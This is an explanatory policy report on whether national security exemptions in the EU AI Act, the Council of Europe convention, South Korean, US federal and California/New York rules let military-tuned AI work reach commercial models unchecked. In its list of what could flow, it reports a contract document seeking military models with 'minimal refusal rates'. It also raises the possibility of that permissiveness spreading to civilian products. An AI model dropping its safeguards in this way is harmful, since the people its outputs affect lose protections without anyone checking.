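# Do national security exemptions create unregulated channels for general AI capabilities?

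## What is a national security exemption, and what would count as an unregulated channel?

A national security exemption is a clause that wholly or partly excludes defence, intelligence or security activity from a law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains one, and the AI rules of many other countries have similar clauses. Armies and intelligence agencies buy versions of the AI models that companies sell to everyone else. Critics of the exemptions therefore ask whether abilities and habits that developers acquire in exempt work can end up in commercial AI without any regulator checking them.

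Suppose a company sells a general AI model to the public, and a defence ministry hires it to tune a version for military analysts. The engineers train that version further on the ministry's examples, notice that it loses track of information in long intelligence reports, and develop a fix. Civilian AI law does not cover the project. A year later, the company applies the same fix to the model it sells to banks and hospitals. The company has transferred no military files or software, but its commercial product now behaves differently because of work that no civilian regulator could see.

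Companies already tune models for military use. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, partly to help the companies "understand and address critical national security needs". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported early deployments of "military-tuned" versions of the most advanced models. It is harder to establish whether the companies apply what they learn from this work to their commercial products. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that the contracts, which reporters sued to obtain, at least allow for it. The companies may receive test datasets and briefings on military missions "to inform development / release of technologies",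 and the Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models". These terms don't show whether any commercial product has improved as a result.

### Dual-use, spin-off and spin-on

EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, with both civil and military uses. Sezal and Giumelli (2022), in *Technology transfer and defence sector dynamics*, call the term "somewhat ill-defined" because some scholars apply it to anything that can be used in both sectors, regardless of where it originated.

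Spin-off is the movement of technology from military to civilian use, with satellite navigation and microchips as the usual examples. Spin-on is the reverse, which Sezal and Giumelli call "spin-in". They interviewed representatives of Dutch defence companies in 2020 and found that knowledge moved both ways, but mostly from the civilian side to the military one. The Netherlands is a small country with many small firms, so the finding may not apply to the United States. It does fit the opening case, where a company supplies a commercial model to the ministry and takes a lesson back. Movement in both directions makes it hard to tell how much the exempt work contributed and how much the company already had.

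### Models and systems

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 academic papers, chosen from 896 for their definitions, and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. Definitions from governments, standards bodies and similar organisations were often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where a model ends and a system begins. Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, the structure of the network. The parameters, often called weights, are the numbers learned in training; anyone who copies them copies the model's abilities. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface through which people or programs use it. A chatbot and a military tool for sorting drone footage are both systems, and they may run on the same model.

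EU law draws a similar line and has a separate category for models of broad ability. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems. A developer can also fine-tune such a model by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose.

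*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers fix a model's capabilities when they train it, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them all. An exemption for one military system can therefore shield work on the underlying model from regulation, even if hundreds of civilian systems are later built on that model.

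### Why states exempt security work, and why critics object

EU legislators gave their reasons for the exemption in *Recital 24*, an explanatory paragraph in the AI Act's preamble. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so an EU-wide law has a weak claim to govern it. The legislators considered public international law a more appropriate framework for military AI, especially for lethal force. They also cited the "operational needs" of security agencies and the national rules that already bind those agencies. Much of the operational argument is about secrecy. Civilian regimes rely on documentation, outside assessors and incident reports, and an army that disclosed how often its software misreads camouflaged vehicles would help an opponent hide them. Some in the defence world think the exemptions protect the sector less than it supposes.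 The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* warns that civilian rules will still affect which tools are on the market and what they cost, because the same technology has civilian and military uses. For the same reason, AI capabilities developed under a defence exemption can also pass into civilian use.

Critics began objecting before the AI Act was final. In EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties group, warned of a "huge regulatory gap". The legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues more generally that opaque AI and secret security programmes together form a "double black box" that makes it harder to hold governments to account, according to Patel's (2025) review of Deeks's book. Deeks wrote in Just Security that secrecy can breed sloppiness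 and groupthink even among well-meaning officials. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exemption contravenes earlier EU case law, and that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, the domain of ordinary policing. The objection closest to commercial AI comes from Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, interviewed by Besliu (2026) in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Ajanovic said that agencies routinely use tools for detecting terrorism against street activists, and that systems designed to treat people as potential threats still do so in civilian life. This objection depends on AI tools leaving the classified world, while Deeks's could hold even if none did.

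### Five conditions

The exempted area is all AI development and use that the exemptions leave outside civilian AI law. In this report, an unregulated channel is a route by which something made in that area reaches commercial use without a check equivalent to the civilian one. Such a channel exists only if all five of the following conditions hold.

1. **Civilian rules do not apply to the work.** The scope clause and the facts of the sale usually settle this. Under the AI Act, a provider that markets a system for both military and civilian purposes has to comply, so evidence of such sales would refute the condition. Confirming it takes more than pointing to a missing rule, because the exemption has to be the reason the rule is missing. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, and found that outside the EU none imposes a binding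 duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Where civilian developers face no such duty either, repealing the exemption would not create one.

2. **No equivalent rules replace them.** Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". A military standard would refute the condition if it covered the same risks as the civilian law and someone outside the project could enforce it. A certificate of battlefield reliability would not be enough where the civilian law asks whether the training data were lawful and representative. An audit showing that a ministry fielded a system under no such standard would count as confirmation.

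3. **The work produces something of general use.** A tester could run the military version and the original model on ordinary civilian tasks. If the military version does no better, and the project yielded no method that works elsewhere, the condition fails. It also fails if commercial developers had the same technique beforehand. Besliu describes a plausible candidate in FaRADAI, an €18 million EU-funded project on AI for military settings where data are scarce. Data are scarce in plenty of civilian settings too.

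4. **It leaves the exempted area.** Contract clauses that let a company reuse what it learned would make this likelier, and shared code or a developer's own account would come close to proving it. Bans on reuse and isolated networks count against it, especially if somebody audits them. Patents are the usual trail for following technology between sectors, but Sezal and Giumelli caution that they work poorly for defence, since some companies choose not to patent.

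5. **Nothing checks it on the way out.** A civilian assessment before sale refutes this condition if it reaches the thing that moved. Ajanovic's complaint is that an assessment at market entry comes too late for regulators to examine fully how developers collected data or trained the model. If that is right, the condition can be false for a model's visible behaviour and true for its history.

All five conditions must hold, so the claim can be improbable even if each condition is likely. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The conditions are unlikely to be independent, though, because a project secret enough to escape outside rules is also one whose exports are hard to trace. The answer may also differ between kinds of export.

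### What could flow

- **Model weights and code.** A company could sell its military version commercially, or build its next public model on top of it.
- **Data.** The Pentagon contracts mention test datasets for military uses. Besliu notes that developers may train military systems on classified data, on data collected without consent, or on data skewed by the operations that produced them.
- **Test results.** A record of where a model fails under hard use tells its developer what to fix, even if the underlying material stays locked away.
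- **People and know-how.** OpenAI's amended contract, as The Intercept reported, provides for company engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands. Engineers who return to commercial work bring their experience with them.
- **Practices.** These include looser rules about what a model may do. One contract document describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says it rejected that wording in a draft, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it. The passage under the same heading in the later classified-network contract is blacked out. A developer that had learned to make a model refuse less could apply the method, or the more permissive attitude behind it, to other customers.

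Scholars of technology transfer sometimes distinguish "hard" transfer, meaning physical components, from "soft" transfer, meaning experience, skills, knowledge and organisation. Everything on this list, including weights, is soft by that definition. A more useful distinction for AI law is between what ships inside the product and what stays with the developer.

The AI Act's main duties apply to products. The duties for general-purpose models begin when the provider places the model on the market. According to *Recital 97*, they do not cover a model used before that point solely for research, development or prototyping. Once the model is on the market, an assessor can test it for a dangerous ability without knowing whether that ability came from military training, but will find only the abilities they think to test for.

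Data are harder to regulate. Sun and colleagues note that Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may already have been embedded in the model, and a remedy aimed at the service could not remove them. Test results, an engineer's memory and a habit of permissiveness are never placed on the market as products, so no duty applies when they reach a commercial developer. An assessor may notice their effects in a finished model without being able to trace the cause.

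Two measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), are a partial exception. Signatories agree to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and to outline the techniques and assets they plan to use to develop that model further over the next six months. If a military version had helped to train a commercial one, an honest report might reveal it. But these commitments cover only companies that sign, and the outline of future techniques need only be "high-level".

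### "Unregulated", "regulated differently" and "regulated in secret"

People who argue about whether military AI is unregulated often mean different things by regulation. The Atlantic Council notes that lawyers usually mean government intervention in the private domain. A looser sense covers any control of an activity by rules, whoever writes them and even if nobody formally enforces them. An army's instructions to its own staff barely count as regulation in the lawyers' sense, so much of the exempted area is unregulated almost by definition. In the looser sense, a page of ethical principles is enough, so hardly anything is unregulated. A better test is whether a rule is equivalent to the civilian law, meaning that it addresses the same risks and someone outside the project can enforce it.

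Work under different rules may or may not pass that test. The Atlantic Council describes a 2024 White House framework for national security AI that prohibited some uses, required greater oversight of others and called for risk assessments before deployment. Rules like these can be stricter than civilian law about lethal force but not address, for instance, the provenance of training data. Anyone who calls such work unregulated has to show which civilian protection is missing.

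An outsider cannot tell a secret rule from one that does not exist. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their count because governments often regulate it through unpublished instruments. DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before awarding the contracts, but did not get a full answer. The office may have tested them thoroughly, lightly or not at all. Deeks said at an event reported by Carnegie Mellon University that AI would make it even harder to identify unlawful government activity in classified settings.

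A gap in the public record therefore does not settle whether the second condition is met. Even a rigorous secret test has limited value once the technology moves into civilian use, because a hospital that buys the resulting model cannot see the test results, and its regulator may not be able to either.

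## Which AI laws exempt defence, intelligence and police work?

The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and South Korea's AI Basic Act all exempt defence and national security work. In the United States, the main rules on federal agencies' use of AI exclude "national security systems". Police get a narrower exemption. The EU's act still covers police AI but relaxes some bans and duties. California and New York regulate the developers of the most advanced models, and the issue there is whether a federal contract can override a developer's duties under state law.

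An exemption may depend on who the user is, what the work is for or what a contract says. Exemptions also vary in how much of the law they set aside and in whether they cover private suppliers as well as the state.

| Law | Trigger | How much of the law it removes | Private suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: defence and national security | Exclusive purpose | All of it, for the exempt sale or use | Exempt too |
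| EU AI Act: police | Law enforcement purpose | Parts of some bans, and some publicity and assessment duties | Keep most duties |
| Council of Europe convention | Subject matter | All of it for defence; states may choose for national security | Depends on national law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Sole purpose | All of it | Exempt for that AI |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Type of system | All of it | Had no direct duties to lose |
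| A state law that yields to federal contracts | Contract terms | Only the duties in conflict | The contractor benefits |

### The EU clause on defence and national security

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved. A separate sentence preserves the member states' powers over national security.

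The exemption depends on purpose, so a defence ministry is not exempt in everything it does. The purpose must also be "exclusively" an exempt one. If a company sells the same face-matching system to an intelligence service and a police force, the act therefore applies to the product, although the intelligence service's own use stays exempt.

The clause also covers use "with or without modification", so military use of an off-the-shelf civilian product is exempt. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes, but under the statute the exemption does not depend on the designer's intention.

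The phrase about entities extends the exemption to private companies. A contractor that analyses drone footage for an army is exempt, and so is a supplier whose product goes only to intelligence agencies. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that this conflicts with EU case law, which confines such exemptions to the state's own activities. It also suggests that few suppliers will profit from the exemption. A company serving both security agencies and police would need two versions of its system, one compliant and one not, and the non-compliant version might cost more than it saved. If so, the exemption mostly helps specialised defence suppliers.

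The exemption in Article 2(3) refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to the European public must therefore meet the act's duties for models, even if an army also uses it. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a variant supplied only to a defence ministry. Read literally, the clause does not exempt models, but the developer could argue that the variant is just a component of an exempt system.

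### How the clause grew

The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, added an exemption for national security. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) compares the two drafts and objects to both.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) pointed out that neither draft defined "military purposes". The EU treaty refers to military operations, assets, means and capabilities, but does not use that term. ECNL asked whether the exemption would cover soldiers who used facial and emotion recognition on a peacekeeping mission. It also doubted that anyone could tell in advance that a technology was exclusively for national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware that NSO Group nominally built for national security but that police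 allegedly also used.

ECNL proposed limiting the military exemption to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy, and making any national security exemption subject to existing EU law. The legislators adopted neither change, and instead added "defence" to the exemption clause and explicitly extended it to private entities.

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, and *The AI Act National Security Exception* dates the final clause to the last stage of those talks. Member states had already tried in 2021 to put almost the same words into a proposed law on the privacy of electronic communications.

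The best evidence of lobbying is *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an analysis of more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022 France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting. An unnamed source in the European Parliament called the fight one of the toughest of the negotiation and said, "we lost it".

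The minutes show clearly what France wanted, but they are weaker evidence that France caused the exemption, because national security had already been in the Council's draft for about a year. The word "maintained" also suggests that France was defending existing text.

### Police: inside the act, with exceptions

The AI Act treats policing as law enforcement, separate from national security, so it covers police systems. Police get exceptions to particular articles.

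The EU AI Act exempts some police work from its outright bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The act generally forbids police to identify people in public by live biometric scanning, such as facial recognition. Exceptions include imminent threats to life, foreseeable terrorist attacks and the search for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. Maggiore and colleagues count sixteen listed crimes.

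The act also bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinion or religion, but *Article 5* excludes categorising biometric data "in the area of law enforcement". The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, so police and border guards can still use it. The act bans predicting crime solely by profiling a person, but Maggiore and colleagues report that predictive policing remains lawful under human oversight.

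Other exceptions concern duties for "high-risk" systems, which the act permits under conditions. Providers normally enter these systems in a public EU database. Under Article 49(4), police, migration and border systems go into a secure section that the public cannot see. Article 46(1) lets a regulator approve a system for exceptional reasons of public security before its conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the act's requirements. In such cases, Article 27(3) can also excuse the user from sending the regulator the results of its assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

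The early approval is temporary. Lydia Belkadi, a KU Leuven researcher quoted in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems*, said the full assessment must follow. The EU's own large databases for policing and migration have more time. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* describes them as totally exempt until 2030.

A company that sells AI to police therefore still has most of a provider's duties, and a regulator can enforce them. But the public can find out less about its police products. If the company later adapts one for shops or landlords, for example, a researcher cannot look up the original in the public database.

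Police organisations and governments pressed for these exceptions. In early 2022 France, as Council president, circulated a proposal that would have made mass biometric surveillance easier and reduced authorities' transparency duties, according to Statewatch's *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of artificial intelligence*. In November 2023, Maggiore and colleagues report, France defended searches for people who express a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge, if they are involved in violent extremism or pose a terrorist risk. Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban.

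An informal group of senior police officers, the European Clearing Board, also lobbied on the act. A document that Statewatch obtained credits the group with "important changes in the Council position" on biometrics and on exceptions for law enforcement, though lobbyists have reason to overstate their success. Governments did not get everything they asked for, and several had wanted the act to allow live facial recognition for dozens more crimes.

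Sources disagree about how broadly governments can apply the exceptions. Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could cite national security to put a climate protest under AI surveillance. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer they interviewed, expects the exceptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office said at an event covered by Biometric Update that member states may adopt stricter rules than the act but not looser ones.

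In an early test of the act, Hungary criminalised participation in Pride events and used facial recognition against protesters, which may have breached the ban on live identification. According to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Hungary had not invoked the national security exemption, and civil liberties groups were asking the Commission to take action against it.

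### Which EU rules apply now

Most of the high-risk duties from which police have exceptions do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank's credit-scoring system is also free of those duties. The first of the five conditions requires that the absence of rules result from the exemption, so the absence of high-risk rules for military AI does not meet it during this period.

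The original bans do apply, and the Omnibus added to them. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's guide, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The ban on abuse material also has a police exception. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows authorities to generate such material to investigate crime, where national law gives them that power.

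### The European convention, South Korea and US agencies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is the only binding international treaty on AI. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

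*The AI Act National Security Exception* finds even this exclusion hard to justify, since the European Convention on Human Rights has no comparable one. EDRi reported that during the negotiations, ECNL and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots opposed blanket exemptions and called for risk assessments before deployment and throughout a system's use.

The convention's exemption is a less certain benefit to suppliers than the AI Act's. The convention binds states, which must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, but have some choice over how to deal with other companies. Whether a defence supplier escapes any duty therefore depends on the national law that implements the convention.

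South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU model. Article 4 excludes AI used solely for national defence or national security. "Solely" has much the same effect as "exclusively" in the EU clause, so a model on general sale is not excluded merely because the armed forces also use it. The exclusion applies to the AI based on its purpose, so it can benefit private developers as well as ministries. The Act leaves the details to a presidential decree, which gives the executive, which runs the armed forces and intelligence services, a large say in how far the exemption extends.

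The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. The closest civilian rules for government use are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI and assess its effects before using it, but it does not cover AI that is part of a national security system.

A federal statute defines that term by what a system does. It covers systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, whether an agency or its contractor operates them, and systems that handle classified information. It also covers other systems critical to military or intelligence missions, unless they do routine administrative work such as payroll. The Pentagon as a whole is therefore not exempt, and the memorandum can cover its ordinary office software.

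The memorandum binds agencies, not the companies that supply them. A developer that sells to a civilian agency may have to provide test results because the agency needs them. The exemption removes that pressure when an agency is buying for a national security system, but it does not remove any legal duties from the developer's commercial business.

### State laws and federal contracts

The official summary of California's SB 53, in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), lists no exemption for defence work. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, which the statute defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the official summary, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic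 risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents.

The summary also does not list an exception for federal contracts, but a summary can omit a minor clause, so only the enacted wording can settle whether there is one. Under such an exception, the act would not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer.

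Such a clause would remove particular duties without exempting the model. Suppose a developer sells a general model to the public and also runs a copy on a classified Pentagon network, under a contract that forbids it to disclose anything about failures on that network. If the classified copy caused a critical safety incident, reporting it to California would breach the contract, so the duty to report it would not apply. The developer would still have to publish its risk framework and report incidents involving the public version.

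A fault found in the copy on the classified network may also exist in the public model, putting civilian users at risk, and the state would not hear of it. Because the agency and the developer write the contract, they could also include a broad confidentiality term that creates the conflict needed to excuse the developer. The word "strictly" would limit this, since the developer would have to show that it could not obey both the law and the contract, and extra cost or inconvenience would not be enough. The clause might change little for classified information, because federal secrecy law already forbids disclosure. It would matter more for findings that are sensitive but unclassified.

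New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections headed "Scope" and "Exceptions". A federal-contract clause would belong there, but the headings do not establish that New York adopted one.

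Both laws may be short-lived. Cooley reports that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so, developers could be freed from these duties in their civilian work too, and a contract exception would no longer matter.

### How common the exemptions are

Schwab and colleagues report in their August 2026 mapping of twenty jurisdictions that exemptions comparable to the EU's recur across the sample, and that the rules that apply to exempt uses instead are often unpublished.

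The dataset leaves out defence, so this is an informed observation. It does not show how many of the twenty jurisdictions have an exemption, how broad each exemption is, or how many jurisdictions publish replacement rules.

The study's figures for civilian AI are more precise, and they show where an exemption could make a difference. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the study are in binding law. The EU and South Korea are the only places in the sample where binding, economy-wide duties to assess risk already apply to AI providers. Japan and Kenya address all four of the study's areas of governance without any binding law, and South Africa had no relevant instrument.

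Among the twenty in the sample, the case that exemptions remove real duties from the makers of general AI is therefore strongest for the EU and South Korea. In the United States, which was outside the sample, the duties that exemptions could remove are mainly the disclosure and reporting rules of California and, from January 2027, New York.

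## When do civilian rules apply again to an exempted AI system?

An exemption from the EU's AI Act lasts only while the system serves an exempt purpose. Once someone uses or sells a military system for something else, the act applies to it. This re-entry into civilian law is the main check on exempt systems that leave military use. In principle, it works reasonably well for finished systems. It works less well for the models inside them, and it doesn't cover what a developer learns from exempt work and uses in its commercial products.

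### What Recital 24 requires

Under *Recital 24*, a military system falls within the act if someone uses it "temporarily or permanently" for civilian, humanitarian, police or public security work. There is no minimum period. Whoever puts the system to the new use is responsible for compliance, not the company that built it for the army. If the system already complies, the new user doesn't have to change anything, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that the user must verify compliance before the new use begins.

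If a company sells a system for both exempt and non-exempt purposes, it must make the system comply from the start. An intelligence agency's own use stays exempt, even if a private operator carries it out. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Besliu that the act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. He is right about the articles, but the recital addresses such systems directly.

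A recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not create duties by itself, so the duties must come from the articles. One of these, Article 25, gives the duties of a provider to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A police force that used a military analysis tool on travellers might therefore have to take on those duties, including the technical documentation. It would need the manufacturer's records to prepare that documentation, but a supplier whose original sale was exempt could argue that it has no duties to the police under the act.

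### Does the exemption cover general-purpose models?

Article 2(3), the defence exemption, covers "AI systems" but does not mention models. Two neighbouring exemptions, for scientific research and for development before release, cover "AI systems or AI models", as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes. The opening paragraph of Article 2 also lists general-purpose models separately from systems. Legislators therefore presumably left models out of the defence exemption on purpose. If so, a ministry can run an exempt system while the developer of the model inside it still has duties. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* takes the same view, though Modulos sells compliance software and its opinion has no legal weight.

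The best counterargument relies on a different sentence of Article 2(3). That sentence protects member states' powers over national security and is not limited to AI systems. A government could argue that the EU would interfere with those powers by demanding documents about a model made solely for an intelligence service, and only the Court of Justice can settle whether that is right.

Under the act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are excused from some of these duties. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more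 than 10²⁵ computing operations.

How far these duties extend to a military version depends partly on who tunes it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the developer does to a model from its main training run onwards, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If this applied to a military version that the developer tunes itself, the duties to update the commercial model's documentation and keep assessing its systemic risk would also cover that version.

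If the ministry does the tuning instead, then like any outside organisation it becomes the provider of the modified model only if it changes the model significantly. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵, and a tuning run of 10²³ operations would reach one percent of it. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold. A ministry could therefore alter a model's behaviour considerably without anyone acquiring duties for the change.

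The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Case one: only the ministry uses the tuned model

The company in the opening example sells a general model in the EU and tunes a version for a defence ministry's analysts. Suppose it trained the original with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and installs the tuned version on the ministry's own servers.

The ministry's system is exempt, so neither the bans nor the high-risk duties apply to it. The company still has its duties for the commercial model. If the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, asked for documents about the tuned version, the company would probably cite the exemption. The Office could reply that the exemption covers only systems and that the tuned version is the same model as the commercial one. Delivering the tuned version privately would not help the company much, because the Commission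 counts copying a model onto a customer's infrastructure as placing it on the market.

Even if the Office won that argument, the public would learn little. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) excludes customer data used to fine-tune a model "for specific purposes" from the summary's section on user data. The ministry's intelligence reports reasonably fit that description. The test results and the engineers' fixes would also stay private. So far, though, nothing has left the exempted area.

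### Case two: border police borrow it for a week

Border police now use the ministry's system to rank travellers by security risk. The act applies from the first day of this use, and the police are responsible for compliance. In December 2026 the bans are in force, so the police may not predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them. But the high-risk duties, which cover tools for assessing travellers, have been postponed to December 2027. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

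Stricter rules will apply from December 2027. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect a repurposed military system to probably be high-risk and so need a CE mark, the label declaring that a product meets EU requirements. They doubt that anything guarantees compliance. A week is hardly long enough to assemble the paperwork for a system that someone else built, so the police would often have to refuse the loan or seek temporary approval under the act on public security grounds. The police might also go ahead without complying, and a regulator might never hear of it because a loan between two state bodies involves no sale or advertising.

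The police could instead try to keep the exemption by calling the week's work national security. The Court of Justice defines national security as protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. It distinguishes this from public security by how serious and specific the threat is. Responding to a warning about a particular planned bombing might qualify, but routine passenger screening should not. However, the force that wants the system is the first to judge whether its work qualifies, and its reasons may be secret.

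### Case three: a bank buys the weights

Weights on their own count as a model, so selling them to a bank falls under the rules for models. If the company sells them, it can no longer claim an exempt purpose. It must document the tuned version, include it in its systemic-risk assessment and give the bank the information it needs to build on the model. If the bank then uses the model to score individuals' creditworthiness, the bank will also have to meet the duties for high-risk systems once those take effect.

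The company must publish a summary of the data it used for tuning, with a link to the summary for the original model. If it first sold the original model before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to publish the original model's summary. It only has to describe a third party's private dataset in general terms, unless the dataset's existence is already public. The bank might learn that the tuning data consisted of non-public government text in two languages, but it would not learn which operations produced the text or what those operations left out.

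More of a model's training can fall outside the model rules if the organisation that tuned the model also sells it. A commercial licence would normally prevent a ministry from reselling a company's model, but a defence contractor could tune a model with openly available weights and sell the result to a bank. If the tuning stayed below the one-third threshold, the contractor would not count as the provider of the modified model, and the original developer would be responsible only for what it had released. Nobody would then have to document the tuning under the model rules. The bank's credit-scoring system would still have to comply with the rules for such systems, and the bank would have to account for training it had not seen.

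### Case four: error reports improve the commercial model

In the last case, the ministry keeps its system but sends the company reports of the system's mistakes, which the company uses to retrain its commercial model. Recital 24 does not apply to this transfer, because the exempt system has not changed purpose and a file of error reports is not an AI system. The company's duties for the commercial model still apply, so it must update the technical documentation, reassess systemic risk and revise the training summary.

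The summary has to cover data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning. The company could not omit the reports merely because they came from an army. How much they would show up depends on what the engineers did with them:

- **Training on the reports themselves.** They would probably count as a private dataset from a third party. The company would confirm that it used such data, tick the box for text, and describe the content and language in general terms. "Non-public reports of errors by a language model, in English" might be enough.
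- **Training on the company's own logs of the ministry's prompts.** The form asks whether the company trained on user interactions. A company with millions of ordinary users may well tick "yes" already.
- **Training on examples that another model wrote to imitate the failures.** This is synthetic data, and the company must identify the model that produced it. If that was the unreleased military version, the company must provide information about it. This can include a general description of its training data, where the company knows it and rights holders need it or its omission would help the company evade other disclosures.
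- **Training on examples that engineers wrote by hand.** These belong under "other sources", with a short narrative description.
- **Using the reports only to choose a better training method or design a new test.** The summary covers training content, so there would be nothing to disclose.

The synthetic data entry is the one most likely to reveal the ministry's role. Without that clue, a truthful summary could easily leave readers unaware that the military was involved.

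The summary also would not show how much the reports mattered. Companies disclose the amount of text as one of three broad ranges. The highest is more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words and parts of words. Ten thousand reports of 1,000 tokens each would add 10 million tokens, a millionth of that figure. But a small set of well-chosen failures can be far more useful to a developer than its size suggests.

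The company must update the summary every six months if further training requires it, or sooner if the change is material. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce this, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office checks whether the company filled in the form correctly and does not trace individual works. It can also request the technical documentation, which covers training, testing and evaluation results. So it could learn more than the public can, but it would need some reason to ask about a ministry's error reports.

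### The narrower reading in La Quadrature du Net

All four cases assume the exemption applies as written, but the Court of Justice may interpret it more narrowly. La Quadrature du Net (2020) concerned telecommunications companies that stored and processed customers' data for national security purposes. The court ruled that a state cannot make EU law inapplicable just by invoking national security. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, reads the judgment as limiting the exception to purely governmental activity. When a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches, EU rules apply and the court can review the state's actions.

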